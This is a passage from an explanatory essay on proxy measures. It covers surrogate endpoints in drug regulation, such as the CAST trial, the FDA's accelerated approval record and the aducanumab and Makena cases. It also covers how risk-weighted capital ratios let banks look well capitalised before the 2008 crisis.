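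Finally, the drug may improve the surrogate in some patients and harm others. Suppose 1,000 patients each have 20 extra heartbeats an hour. In 900 of them the extra beats are harmless, and the drug cuts these to 5 an hour, leaving their risk of death at 2%. In the other 100 the extra beats are dangerous, and the drug raises them to 60 an hour, which increases the risk of death from 10% to 40%. The average number of extra beats falls by almost half, from 20 to 10.5 an hour, but deaths more than double, from 28 to 58. The average falls because the drug reduces extra beats in the many patients for whom they were harmless.

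CAST was probably not a case of this last kind, because the investigators randomised only patients whose extra beats had already decreased on a drug. A direct harmful effect is the most likely explanation, given the excess deaths from arrhythmia, but the investigators did not know the mechanism when they reported the final results.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives one set of three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Within each group, a better surrogate value must go with a better outcome. The treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate in the right direction, not just the average. Treated patients must also do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The hypothetical drug in the table meets every condition except the last. Checking that condition requires waiting for the outcome, which the surrogate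 was meant to avoid.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recounts three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele suggests researchers ask in advance. Might the treatment do direct harm? Might a common cause explain the correlation between the surrogate and the outcome? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome? If the answer each time is "probably not", there is more reason to trust the surrogate. But the answers depend heavily on who gives them, and before CAST many cardiologists might well have said "probably not" to all three.

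Doctors' reactions to a surrogate can also weaken its link to the outcome, much as in causal Goodhart. Buyse and colleagues give the example of doctors who prescribe more aggressive treatment after surgery when a breast cancer patient has not had a complete response. If that treatment works, patients given a drug with a low response rate can survive as long as those given a drug with a high one, even if the response itself prolongs life.

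### Checking a surrogate across many trials

The usual way to test a surrogate now is to look at a whole set of completed trials. Each trial $i$ provides an estimate $\alpha_i$ of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and an estimate $\beta_i$ of its effect on the outcome. Plot one against the other, with one point per trial, and fit a line:

$$\beta_i = a + b\,\alpha_i + e_i$$

The *trial-level R-squared* is the share of the variation in $\beta_i$ that the line accounts for. If it is close to 1, researchers can predict a new drug's effect on the outcome fairly accurately from its effect on the surrogate, while a value close to 0 means the effect on the surrogate is almost no help. Because each treatment effect comes from a randomised comparison, patients' underlying health cannot create this relationship, though it can create a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome across individual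 patients. But the trials differ in ways that nobody randomised, so even a good fit does not prove that the surrogate causes the outcome.

The trial-level R-squared for complete response in breast cancer was 0.03. Buyse and colleagues contrast this with an R-squared of 0.85 for disease-free survival, the time until relapse or death, in eight trials of early HER2-positive breast cancer with 21,480 patients. That is a strong result, but the analysis left out one outlying trial, and some of the relationship is automatic because disease-free survival also counts deaths.

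There is no obvious R-squared threshold for accepting a surrogate. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of medicines, uses the correlation coefficient $r$, whose square is R-squared in this simple case. *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis* reports that IQWiG accepts a surrogate if the lower confidence limit of $r$ is above 0.85, and draws no conclusion about validity if the upper limit is below 0.7. The HER2 result has a lower limit of 0.67 for R-squared, or about 0.82 for $r$, so even this success would apparently fall just short of IQWiG's threshold for acceptance.

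For cases in the middle, IQWiG uses the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict, with 95% confidence, at least some benefit on the outcome. To find it, researchers draw a band on the plot around the fitted line, wide enough that it should contain 95% of new trials, and see where the band's lower edge crosses zero benefit. A weaker relationship between surrogate and outcome widens the band, so a new drug has to move the surrogate further to reach the threshold.

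Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, calculated this threshold for blood pressure drugs. Giving larger trials more weight and allowing for some error in the blood pressure readings, they found a threshold of 7.1 mmHg for systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) and 2.4 mmHg for diastolic pressure (the lower number). So if a new drug reduced systolic pressure by 10 mmHg more than placebo did, one could predict with reasonable confidence that it would prevent strokes. A reduction of 5 mmHg would be too small to support that prediction, although the drug might still prevent some strokes. The trial-level R-squared was only 0.41 for systolic pressure and 0.64 for diastolic, lower than one might expect for a measure that many researchers treat as the gold standard.

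All this takes a lot of data. Lassere and colleagues found 197 individual trials of blood pressure drugs that had lasted more than six months. Only 18 met all the requirements, which included a comparison with placebo or no treatment, usable blood pressure readings and at least five strokes in each group. Those 18 had enrolled nearly 100,000 patients. Even then, a prediction from the surrogate keeps some error. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that this error remains however large the new trial is, whereas a trial that measures the outcome directly can reduce its error by enrolling more people.

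Drug makers are best placed to produce these data, but once the FDA has approved a drug on a surrogate, its maker may have little reason to run a trial that might show the surrogate to be worthless. The Federation of American Scientists also reports that drug developers treat the FDA's table as a list of accepted measures when they design their trials, whatever the evidence for each entry. The federation wants public agencies to pay for more of the validation.

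A strong correlation between a surrogate and survival can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, ten trials with 1,744 patients gave a trial-level R-squared of 0.98 between survival and progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients found only 0.46. Buyse and colleagues point to better treatments for patients whose cancer has started growing again. These treatments affect how long patients live but come too late to affect progression-free survival.

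DeMets and colleagues warn against assuming that a surrogate that works for chemotherapy will also work for checkpoint inhibitors (drugs that help the immune system attack tumours), because the two types of drug act on cancers in different ways. Across 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, the correlation between the effect on tumour shrinkage and the effect on survival was only 0.57. For progression-free survival, the correlation with survival was 0.42, apparently because the measure misses some of the drugs' longer-term benefits. A bad surrogate can therefore lead a regulator to reject a useful drug as well as to approve a harmful one. DeMets and colleagues add that a surrogate may not even work for another drug in the same class, since the second drug may have side effects that the first one lacks.

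### Surrogates that held up

Blood pressure has survived much more testing than most surrogates. People with high blood pressure have more strokes, and in randomised trials, drugs that lowered it reduced strokes by roughly the amount that studies of untreated people would suggest. The trials that Lassere and colleagues used covered all the main classes of blood pressure drug, which work in different ways, so it is less likely that strokes fell because of some other property of one type of drug. DeMets and colleagues also give blood pressure as an example of a validated surrogate, though only for trials of drugs that lower it.

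HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is another widely used surrogate. Because the virus causes the disease, there is good reason to expect that suppressing it will help. Babiker, Breckenridge and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Human immunodeficiency virus type 1 RNA level and CD4 count*, combining data on 13,045 people from 16 randomised trials of one class of HIV drugs. Treatments that reduced the virus more also tended to do more to delay AIDS and death.

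When Babiker and colleagues analysed viral load together with the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks, only the change in CD4 count still predicted the outcome significantly. Treatments with similar effects on both measures could differ in how well they delayed AIDS or death. The case for viral load as a surrogate became stronger after doctors introduced combination therapies in 1996. These therapies suppress the virus and, judging from observational data, roughly halve the death rate among people with HIV.

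The theory behind the heart drugs in CAST rested on a plausible mechanism and a correlation between extra heartbeats and sudden death. No randomised trial had shown that patients lived longer when a drug suppressed the extra beats, let alone trials of several kinds of drug. There was also less reason to think that the extra beats caused the deaths than that HIV causes AIDS, because a damaged heart could have caused both the beats and the deaths.

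Even a good surrogate is valid only for particular outcomes. When Lassere and colleagues repeated their analysis with deaths in place of strokes, they could not establish a threshold for blood pressure. For deaths from cardiovascular disease, the threshold seemed to be approaching 25 mmHg of systolic pressure, more than three times the threshold for strokes. A regulator could reasonably approve a new blood pressure drug because it should prevent strokes, but would need other evidence that it helps patients live longer.

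## What has happened to drugs approved on surrogate endpoints?

Few surrogates have nearly as much evidence behind them as blood pressure. For serious diseases with few good treatments, the FDA can approve a drug on a weaker surrogate if the company agrees to test afterwards whether the drug helps patients, but companies have often been slow to do this. In cancer, which accounts for most of these approvals, trials have so far shown longer survival for fewer than a third of the approved uses.

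### The accelerated approval bargain

The FDA introduced *accelerated approval* in 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis. The company first shows, often in a small trial with no control group, that its drug improves a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The FDA then lets the company sell the drug while it runs a required *confirmatory trial* to verify the benefit. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company never finishes it, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

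Each approval covers one *indication*, a particular use such as treating lung cancer with a certain mutation. A drug can therefore lose one indication and stay on sale for others.

The original rule already let the FDA withdraw a drug if its maker was not pursuing the confirmatory trial diligently, as FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) points out. But companies already selling their drugs had little reason to hurry. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that in 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were behind schedule.

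Accelerated approval requires a follow-up trial to check whether the drug benefits patients. If the FDA considers a surrogate validated, however, it can grant regular approval without requiring another trial. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that most adult cancer approvals of the past two decades were regular approvals of this kind, for new uses of drugs. The record of accelerated approval therefore covers only the surrogates that drug companies had promised to follow up.

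### What later trials showed about cancer drugs

The most thorough accounting comes from Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*. They took 90 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, and checked what had become of each by November 2024:

| Status | Indications | Survival benefit shown | No benefit shown, or unknown |
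|---|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 51 | 25 | 26 |
| Confirmatory trial still going | 23 | 2 | 21 |
| Withdrawn | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 27 | 63 |

Of the 63 in the last column, 30 had gone through randomised trials that found no survival benefit. For the other 33, nobody knew.

Naci and colleagues then estimated how much early access had extended the lives of people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for those aged 65 and over. About 179,000 of them took one of these drugs while its benefit was still unconfirmed. Some 17% took it for an indication that was later withdrawn, and 45% for one that was later shown to prolong life. For each indication, the researchers used trial results to model how much longer these patients lived than they would have on the standard treatment. They estimated a total gain of about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, or roughly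 five months per patient.

That average is misleading, because three indications (one for melanoma and two for lung cancer) produced 68% of the gain. Forty-one of the 90 produced none, and four seem to have shortened lives. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. US analysts usually consider $100,000 to $150,000 good value. The cost per year gained was only about $26,000 for melanoma but $4.5 million for breast cancer, where 31,000 patients gained an average of 19 days.

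Three of the six breast cancer drugs prolonged life. The FDA settled the status of those three after an average of 16 months, but took 36 months for the three without a survival benefit. Many more patients therefore had time to take the drugs that did not prolong life, which helps explain the poor result.

The model misses some gains because it assigns none where survival data are missing and stops counting in 2022, although some patients will have lived longer. It also overstates some gains because it includes survival differences that were not statistically significant and excludes side effects.

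The delay in breast cancer fits a wider pattern. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 166 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them to full approval, after a median of 3.1 years, and 30 had been withdrawn. Among the converted indications, those with a proven survival benefit took a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 for the rest. Drugs with the FDA's most serious safety warning took 4.6 years, compared with 2.9 for those without it.

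So patients tended to wait longest for evidence on the drugs they had most reason to worry about. Companies may prolong trials they expect to fail. Another, more innocent explanation is that large benefits show up in trials sooner than small ones. Tibau and colleagues suggest that doctors should treat a long delay as a warning sign, which seems sensible under either explanation.

Conversion took 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial had already begun by approval, and 5.6 years when it had not. This is the main evidence for requiring companies to start these trials early, though part of the difference may arise because companies start early on drugs they already trust.

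Regular approvals do not look much better. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) covers 392 cancer drug approvals, both regular and accelerated, from 2006 to January 2023. Eighty-seven were based on a survival benefit from the start. Later trials tested another 147 for survival and found a benefit in 38. In total, 125 approvals (32%) had evidence that the drug prolongs life. Another 130 had not been tested for survival, and 28 had left the market.

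The true share of drugs that prolong life is probably higher than 32%, both because of the untested drugs and because many trials let control patients switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which shrinks any difference in survival. A drug can also make patients feel better without extending their lives, though it is unclear how often this happens. Naci and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 5% of cancer drugs improved quality of life, while Tibau and colleagues found an improvement in 14 of the 35 confirmatory trials that reported on it.

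### When one surrogate confirms another

The FDA counts a drug's benefit as "verified" once it has converted the approval, but for 26 of the 51 verified indications in the table, the confirming evidence was another surrogate. For example, the FDA may approve a drug because it shrinks tumours, and later convert the approval because patients go longer before their tumours grow. Elbaz and colleagues note that recent FDA guidance still permits this. The second measure can add information, particularly if the second trial has a control group and the first did not, but it doesn't establish whether patients live longer or feel better.

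The FDA sometimes converts an accelerated approval to a regular one on the same surrogate endpoint. *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* (McIntyre, 2024) describes capmatinib, a lung cancer drug that won accelerated approval in 2020 based on how often it shrank tumours, and for how long, in a trial without a control group. Two years later the FDA granted regular approval on the same two measures from the same trial, which had grown from 97 patients to 160. Such conversions may be getting more common. In an analysis that McIntyre discusses, none of the 28 conversions from 2013 to 2020 rested on tumour shrinkage alone, but 7 of the 19 from 2021 to 2023 did.

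Steve Usdin, an editor at the trade publication BioCentury, called that analysis "intellectual malpractice", arguing that missing survival data do not show that a drug fails to prolong life. He has a good example in chronic myeloid leukaemia, where the FDA converted approvals because the drugs had cleared most signs of the disease from patients' blood and bone marrow. McIntyre agrees that this was reasonable, because earlier research had validated those measures against survival. The problem is that the FDA uses the word "verified" for both the leukaemia drugs and capmatinib.

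This is metric displacement at the second stage of the process. The confirmatory trial was supposed to show whether improving the surrogate also improved the outcome, but the goal has partly become completing a trial that the FDA will accept.

### Aducanumab

The FDA usually relies on a surrogate because nobody has measured the outcome yet. But it turned to a surrogate for aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after the evidence on the outcome was disappointing.

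Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brain and that doctors can measure with scans. According to a long-standing theory, the plaques set off inflammation that damages neurons, so removing them should slow mental decline. However, *Proxy Praxis* (Institute for Progress, 2025) recounts that by 2021 several large trials had shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow this decline.

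The FDA's outside advisers voted against regular approval. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agency's statisticians found no association between changes in amyloid and patients' clinical results in the main trials. In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval anyway, on the grounds that a drop in amyloid was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Three of the advisers resigned. A congressional investigation later raised the possibility that the agency had used accelerated approval as a workaround for a drug that could not meet the normal standard.

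Biogen, the manufacturer, priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. Medicare then took the unusual step of covering the drug only for patients in approved trials that measured clinical outcomes, which in effect restored the requirement that the drug regulator had set aside. Biogen eventually took the drug off the market.

Amyloid has some value as a surrogate. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that companies have run large trials of eight antibodies that clear amyloid plaques, and that two, lecanemab and donanemab, showed some sign of slowing decline. But a regulator who had seen only the brain scans would have struggled to pick out those two.

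### Makena and other slow withdrawals

Makena was a synthetic hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In the trial behind its approval, 36.3% of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% on placebo, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women*. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2011, reasoning that fewer early births would probably mean healthier babies.

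*Progesterone Exposure in Pregnancy, Obstetric Stabilization, and Developmental Outcomes* reports that the larger confirmatory trial found no reduction in births before 35 weeks or in illness among newborns. Unlike the drugs in CAST, this one did not clearly improve even the intermediate measure. The first trial's result may have been partly luck. The investigators stopped that trial early because the benefit looked so clear, and trials stopped for this reason tend to exaggerate the effect, since good luck helps a trial reach the threshold for stopping. The women in the two trials may also have differed.

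The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022, and the FDA ordered the withdrawal in April 2023, according to The Hospitalist. Covis, which owned the drug by then, complied but stressed that Makena had been the only approved treatment for these women (Covis, 2023). Doctors had been able to prescribe it for about twelve years, including two and a half after the FDA proposed withdrawing it. Its possible side effects included blood clots and depression.

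Fortune (2023) describes this as the first time the FDA had formally forced such a drug off the market, since other companies had withdrawn theirs voluntarily once the agency made its intentions clear. Genentech had similarly contested the withdrawal of a single indication. In 2008, the FDA gave Genentech's drug bevacizumab accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found no survival benefit, which Kaltenboeck and colleagues link to deaths caused by the treatment itself. The FDA moved to withdraw the indication in late 2010, and Genentech's appeal kept it in place for another 11 months.

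Only three companies have contested a withdrawal, so appeals explain little of the overall delay. Unfinished trials can keep an unproven drug on sale for much longer. The FDA approved pralatrexate for a rare lymphoma in 2009, when no confirmatory trial had begun. Enrolment became harder once doctors were using the drug in standard care, and another company later bought the drug. The current trial should finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

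### The 2022 reform and what followed

A law Congress passed in late 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs and made companies report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year.

Two draft guidance documents give the details. The first, from December 2024, rules out accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial would not be feasible, according to RAPS. Under the second, the FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a trial counts as under way only if the company has started enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date and is making enough progress to meet it. The FDA had still not finalised this framework in May 2026, according to Anbil's *Here's How FDA's Accelerated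 Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* (2026).

Withdrawals have become more common and apparently faster. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six cancer indications withdrawn between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since. They also cite an analysis that found the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. Some of that fall may be due to the cutoff date, because a drug approved in 2020 can appear in the later figures only if it was withdrawn within four years. The increase in withdrawals also began before the new law. Only one company has contested a withdrawal since the law passed. The maker of Pepaxto, a myeloma drug, did so for seven months, which is much shorter than Makena's 30 months but not far below bevacizumab's 11.

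The reform mostly concerns speed and does little to stop the FDA from accepting weak evidence as confirmation or overlooking a failed trial. Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, won accelerated approval in June 2023 because it raised levels of a shortened version of a muscle protein that these patients lack. In the confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA still granted regular approval in 2024 for patients who could walk, and extended accelerated approval to those who could not. Anbil reports that three review teams and two senior officials had advised against the decision. Supporters pointed to better results on some secondary measures, such as the time boys took to stand up, which many parents considered meaningful.

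In 2025, after patients died of liver failure, the FDA asked the manufacturer to suspend shipments. That November it removed the indication for patients who could not walk and added its most serious safety warning. The agency acted on these safety problems faster than it had acted on Makena, but it never used the failed trial as grounds for withdrawal.

The FDA sets a high standard for surrogates that go through its formal qualification programme. Bone density qualified for osteoporosis trials only in December 2025, after an effort that began in 2013 and drew on decades of existing data. Older surrogates, however, stay in use with little review. The Institute for Progress cites an analysis of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer, which found no published meta-analysis for 22 of them and consistently strong evidence for only three.

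The FDA is also relaxing its requirements for rare diseases. In February 2026 it proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway, which would let companies skip some trial requirements for very rare conditions where a randomised trial is not feasible (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Unveils New Framework to Speed Ultra-Rare Drug Approvals*, 2026). In October it announced a broader plan for more flexible reviews of rare disease drugs (Jensen, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, 2026). When a disease has only a few dozen patients, a conventional trial may be impossible, but having so few patients also makes it very difficult to discover that a mechanism is less plausible than it seemed.

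### How strong is the case for surrogates?

The best argument for accelerated approval is that it got some very good drugs to patients years earlier. These include the early HIV drugs and imatinib, which transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia. Merck says the pathway made its cancer drug pembrolizumab available about three years sooner.

An industry-sponsored study estimated that early access to cancer drugs added 263,000 years of life in total, more than three times the figure from the Medicare analysis by Naci and colleagues. Naci and colleagues object that the study left out 47% of the eligible indications and relied partly on non-randomised trials. The study's total is higher because it covers about 911,000 patients across the US, five times as many as the Medicare analysis. Its gain per patient is only about three and a half months, compared with five months in the Medicare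 analysis.

Both estimates therefore support the claim that early access has helped patients on average. They give less support to the programme's breadth, because a few drugs produced much of the benefit. The people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed considered a large effect on the surrogate a good sign that a drug would succeed, so a programme limited to drugs with large effects might have kept much of the gain. Medicare's cost per year of life gained would have fallen by about a third if faster confirmation had limited early access to at most 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial.

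Defenders also argue that surrogates encourage companies to invest. Companies usually file patents long before approval, so each extra year of trials leaves one year less to sell the drug without competition. The Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers, where 92% of approvals relied on surrogates, with solid tumours, where 53% did. Blood cancers attracted more than twice as much private research investment. The study estimated that getting a drug to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Shorter trials do give companies a reason to invest, but the comparison is suggestive at best because blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways.

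In theory, this should matter most for early-stage disease, where patients live so long that a survival trial could outlast the patent. But approvals show little shift towards early treatment. Elbaz and colleagues examined 392 approvals, 78% of which relied on surrogates. Of the 392, 85% were for metastatic or otherwise advanced cancer and only 20 were for treatment given before or after surgery, though that number might have been even lower without surrogates. Accelerated approval is poorly suited to directing money towards earlier treatment because it is meant for patients with few other options, who in cancer often have advanced disease. Better-validated surrogates that can support regular approval, such as disease-free survival in early HER2-positive breast cancer, seem more likely to do that.

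## How did banks near failure report healthy capital ratios before 2008?

A bank's ability to survive a crisis becomes clear only in a crisis, whereas a trial can eventually show a cancer drug's effect on survival. Regulators therefore judge banks by a proxy. From 1988 the main one was the *risk-weighted capital ratio*, which compares a bank's capital with its assets, weighted by their assumed risk. In the years before 2008 many large banks reported higher ratios while borrowing more heavily, because the assumed risk of their assets grew more slowly than the assets did. The ratio also didn't measure whether a bank could keep borrowing, and losing that ability brought down Northern Rock and Bear Stearns.

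### Why regulators weight assets

A bank lends out money that it has mostly borrowed from depositors and investors. *Capital* is roughly the part it has not borrowed, meaning what shareholders paid in plus the profits the bank has kept. The bank lends this money out too, rather than holding it as cash for emergencies. A bank with 100 of loans might have 95 of borrowing and 5 of capital. If its customers fail to repay 3, its capital falls to 2 and it can still repay everyone it borrowed from. A loss of 6 would make the bank insolvent, because it would owe more than it owns.

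Shareholders often want a bank to hold less capital because the same profit then gives a higher return. A yearly profit of 1 is a 20% return on capital of 5, but a 50% return on capital of 2. Small depositors each have too little at stake to monitor the bank, so regulators set a minimum.

The simplest capital requirement would be a minimum *leverage ratio*, which is capital divided by total assets. It would require the same capital for government bonds as for an equal amount of loans to struggling companies. The loans pay more interest, so a bank under this rule has a reason to sell its bonds and make such loans instead.

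Risk weights were an attempt to fix this. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), now known as Basel I, was an agreement among central banks and supervisors from a dozen countries. It set a weight of 0% for cash and for the debts of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Loans to banks in those countries got 20%, home mortgages 50%, and loans to companies 100%. If $A_i$ is the amount of each asset and $w_i$ its weight, the rule was

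$$\frac{\text{capital}}{\sum_i w_i A_i} \geq 8\%$$

International banks had until the end of 1992 to comply. The Committee argued that this ratio was fairer than a leverage ratio for comparing countries with different kinds of banks, and that it did not discourage banks from holding safe assets. It could also count promises that do not appear on the balance sheet, such as guarantees.

Suppose a bank has 60 of company loans and 40 of mortgages. Its risk-weighted assets are 60 + 20 = 80, so it needs 6.4 of capital. Now suppose it swaps everything for 100 of top-rated securities with a weight of 20%, which US regulators gave to top-rated slices of loan pools in 2001. Its risk-weighted assets fall to 20 and it needs only 1.6 of capital. If the bank pays the difference out to shareholders and borrows to replace it, its ratio is still 8%, but it has three quarters less capital to absorb losses.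 A loss of 2% of its assets, which would have used up less than a third of its capital before the swap, would now make it insolvent.

If the securities are about a quarter as risky as the old loans, the rule is working as intended. But the ratio cannot be used to test whether they are, because its denominator is calculated using that assumption.

The rules were also loose about what counted as capital, the numerator of the ratio. Only half of the required capital had to be shareholders' money and published reserves. The rest could include subordinated debt, which the bank repays only after its other lenders. The Basel Committee noted that this debt cannot absorb losses unless the bank goes into liquidation. The bank with 100 of securities in the example could therefore have as little as 0.8 of shareholders' money behind them.

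The Committee acknowledged that some of the weights were "broad-brush judgements" and warned that capital ratios, taken in isolation, could be misleading.

### Moving risk out of the ratio

A capital rule with a few broad categories gives banks a reason to look for the riskiest assets in each one. Under the 1988 risk weights, a loan to a company close to default required the same capital as a loan to a strong multinational, but paid much more interest. Banks could also rearrange their business so that their required capital fell by more than their risk did, a practice called *regulatory arbitrage*.

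The main tool for this was *securitisation*. A bank sells a pool of loans to a separate company, which pays for them by issuing securities to investors, usually in slices. For example, 100 of corporate loans might back a senior slice of 90 and a junior slice of 10 that takes the first losses. If the bank kept the loans, it would need 8 of capital. If other banks buy the senior slice and it has a top rating, they need only 90 × 20% × 8% = 1.44 in total.

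This need not make banks less safe. If a pension fund buys the junior slice, the fund absorbs the first 10 of losses, and the banks' 1.44 of capital covers losses beyond that. The banking system could then withstand losses of 11.44 on these loans, up from 8. Banks become less safe when they keep the risk but no longer hold the capital against it.

*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) found roughly this in its study of *conduits*, companies that large banks set up to hold assets off their own balance sheets. A conduit typically bought assets that took three to five years to pay off and funded them with commercial paper, a form of short-term debt that usually fell due within 30 days. It therefore had to sell new paper about every month to repay the old. Conduits' outstanding paper doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007,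 when it was the largest money market instrument in the United States.

Investors bought the paper largely because the sponsoring bank guaranteed it. Most banks used a *liquidity guarantee*, a promise to repay the paper when it fell due as long as the conduit's assets were not in default. This left the bank with nearly all of the risk, even though the guarantee appeared to cover only a temporary shortage of buyers and leave the risk of bad loans with investors. The contracts usually defined default by a slow-moving measure, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments, so the paper almost always fell due before the assets officially defaulted.

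Regulators treated the guarantee as a minor commitment. The 1988 agreement gave a weight of zero to promises lasting a year or less, on the grounds that they "generally carry only low risk". Banks needed at most a tenth as much capital for liquidity guarantees as for the same assets on their balance sheets, or 0.8 instead of 8 for every 100 of company loans.

Banks might have had other reasons to use conduits. A sponsor usually knows more about the assets than outside investors do, and a guarantee gives it a reason to choose them carefully. Acharya and colleagues point out that this does not explain why banks kept all the risk instead of only some of it.

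The evidence for regulatory arbitrage is fairly strong. The market stopped growing in 2001, when regulators considered raising the capital requirement for these guarantees after Enron collapsed, and grew again after they decided in 2004 against a large increase. Banks in Spain and Portugal, where regulators did not allow the capital saving, sponsored no conduits. Large banks with less equity relative to their total assets issued more of the guaranteed paper, but issuance was much more weakly linked to their risk-weighted ratios, as one would expect if banks were keeping the official ratio steady while their actual cushion shrank.

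On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that had invested in mortgage securities, which alarmed buyers of commercial paper. By December the conduits' outstanding paper had fallen to $833 billion. Investors with liquidity guarantees got all their money back, and only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. The banks bore most of the losses. Acharya and colleagues estimate these losses at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value.

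Credit ratings helped at almost every step. Most conduits could buy only assets with the top rating or of similar quality. Money market funds, the main buyers of the conduits' paper, could by law hold only highly rated debt, and the bank's guarantee secured a high rating for the paper. A rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay, so a risk weight that depends on a rating is a proxy based on another proxy. If one of two securities with the same rating pays more interest, investors probably consider it riskier, but a bank needs no more capital to hold it.

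### How internal models lowered the weights

The Committee knew that its categories were crude. In 1996 it let banks use their own statistical models for market risk, the risk of losses on assets they trade. A second agreement, Basel II, extended this approach to loans in 2004. A bank could either use standard weights, which now depended partly on external credit ratings, or ask its supervisor for permission to use *internal models*. According to *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a history of bank capital, the Committee expected large banks' methods to be more accurate and rewarded their use with lower requirements. This reward also gave banks a reason to adopt internal models even if they were not more accurate.

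For mortgages, a bank with approval to use internal models had to estimate two numbers. The first is the probability of default, $PD$, the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. The second is the loss given default, $LGD$, the share of the loan that the bank loses when that happens. Basel II then gave the required capital $K$ as a share of the loan:

$$K = LGD \times \left[ N\!\left( \frac{G(PD) + \sqrt{R}\; G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}} \right) - PD \right]$$

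Here $N$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $G$ is its inverse. The correlation $R$ reflects how much borrowers get into trouble at the same time. Basel II fixed it at 0.15 for mortgages. The term with $N$ is the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. The formula subtracts the average default rate because banks are supposed to cover ordinary losses with the interest they charge and the provisions they set aside.

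Suppose a bank expects 1% of its mortgage borrowers to default in an average year and to lose 20% of the loan each time. The formula predicts that 11% will default in a one-in-a-thousand bad year. Required capital is therefore 20% × (11% − 1%), or about 2% of the loan, compared with 4% under the 1988 rules. If the bank lowers its estimate of average defaults to 0.5%, the predicted default rate in the bad year falls to 6.7% and required capital falls to about 1.25%. Required capital is also proportional to the share of the loan lost in a default, so halving that estimate as well would lower it to about 0.6%.

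A bank could easily make such a revision in good faith. In the model behind the formula, mortgages with a true average default rate of 1% have a rate below 0.5% in about 45% of years, because a few very bad years pull up the average. Basel II asked for at least five years of data, but for a British bank in 2007 those were mostly years of rising house prices. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2012) also finds signs that some banks used their models strategically to look stronger.

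### What the banks reported

*Epilogue* compares the thirteen largest commercial banks in the UK, the US and Switzerland in 2000 and 2006. Their core capital fell as a share of total assets but rose as a share of risk-weighted assets. At the two big Swiss banks, UBS and Credit Suisse, risk-weighted assets dropped from 25% of total assets to 16%. A bank that just meets the minimum of 8% of risk-weighted assets has capital worth 2% of its total assets at the 25% level and 1.3% at the 16% level.

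Banks might have bought safer assets or found ways to get lower risk weights for similar ones. Basel II's loan models cannot explain the change, since Britain and Switzerland introduced them only in 2007 and the US did so even later. Securitisation, top-rated securities and the older models for trading assets could all have played a part, but the totals do not show how much each contributed.

UBS described itself in 2006 as "one of the best capitalised financial institutions in the world". This was true by its risk-weighted ratio, but neither UBS nor Credit Suisse had ever been more indebted by the ratio of capital to total assets. The Swiss authorities had to rescue UBS in October 2008, after it lost heavily on US mortgage securities.

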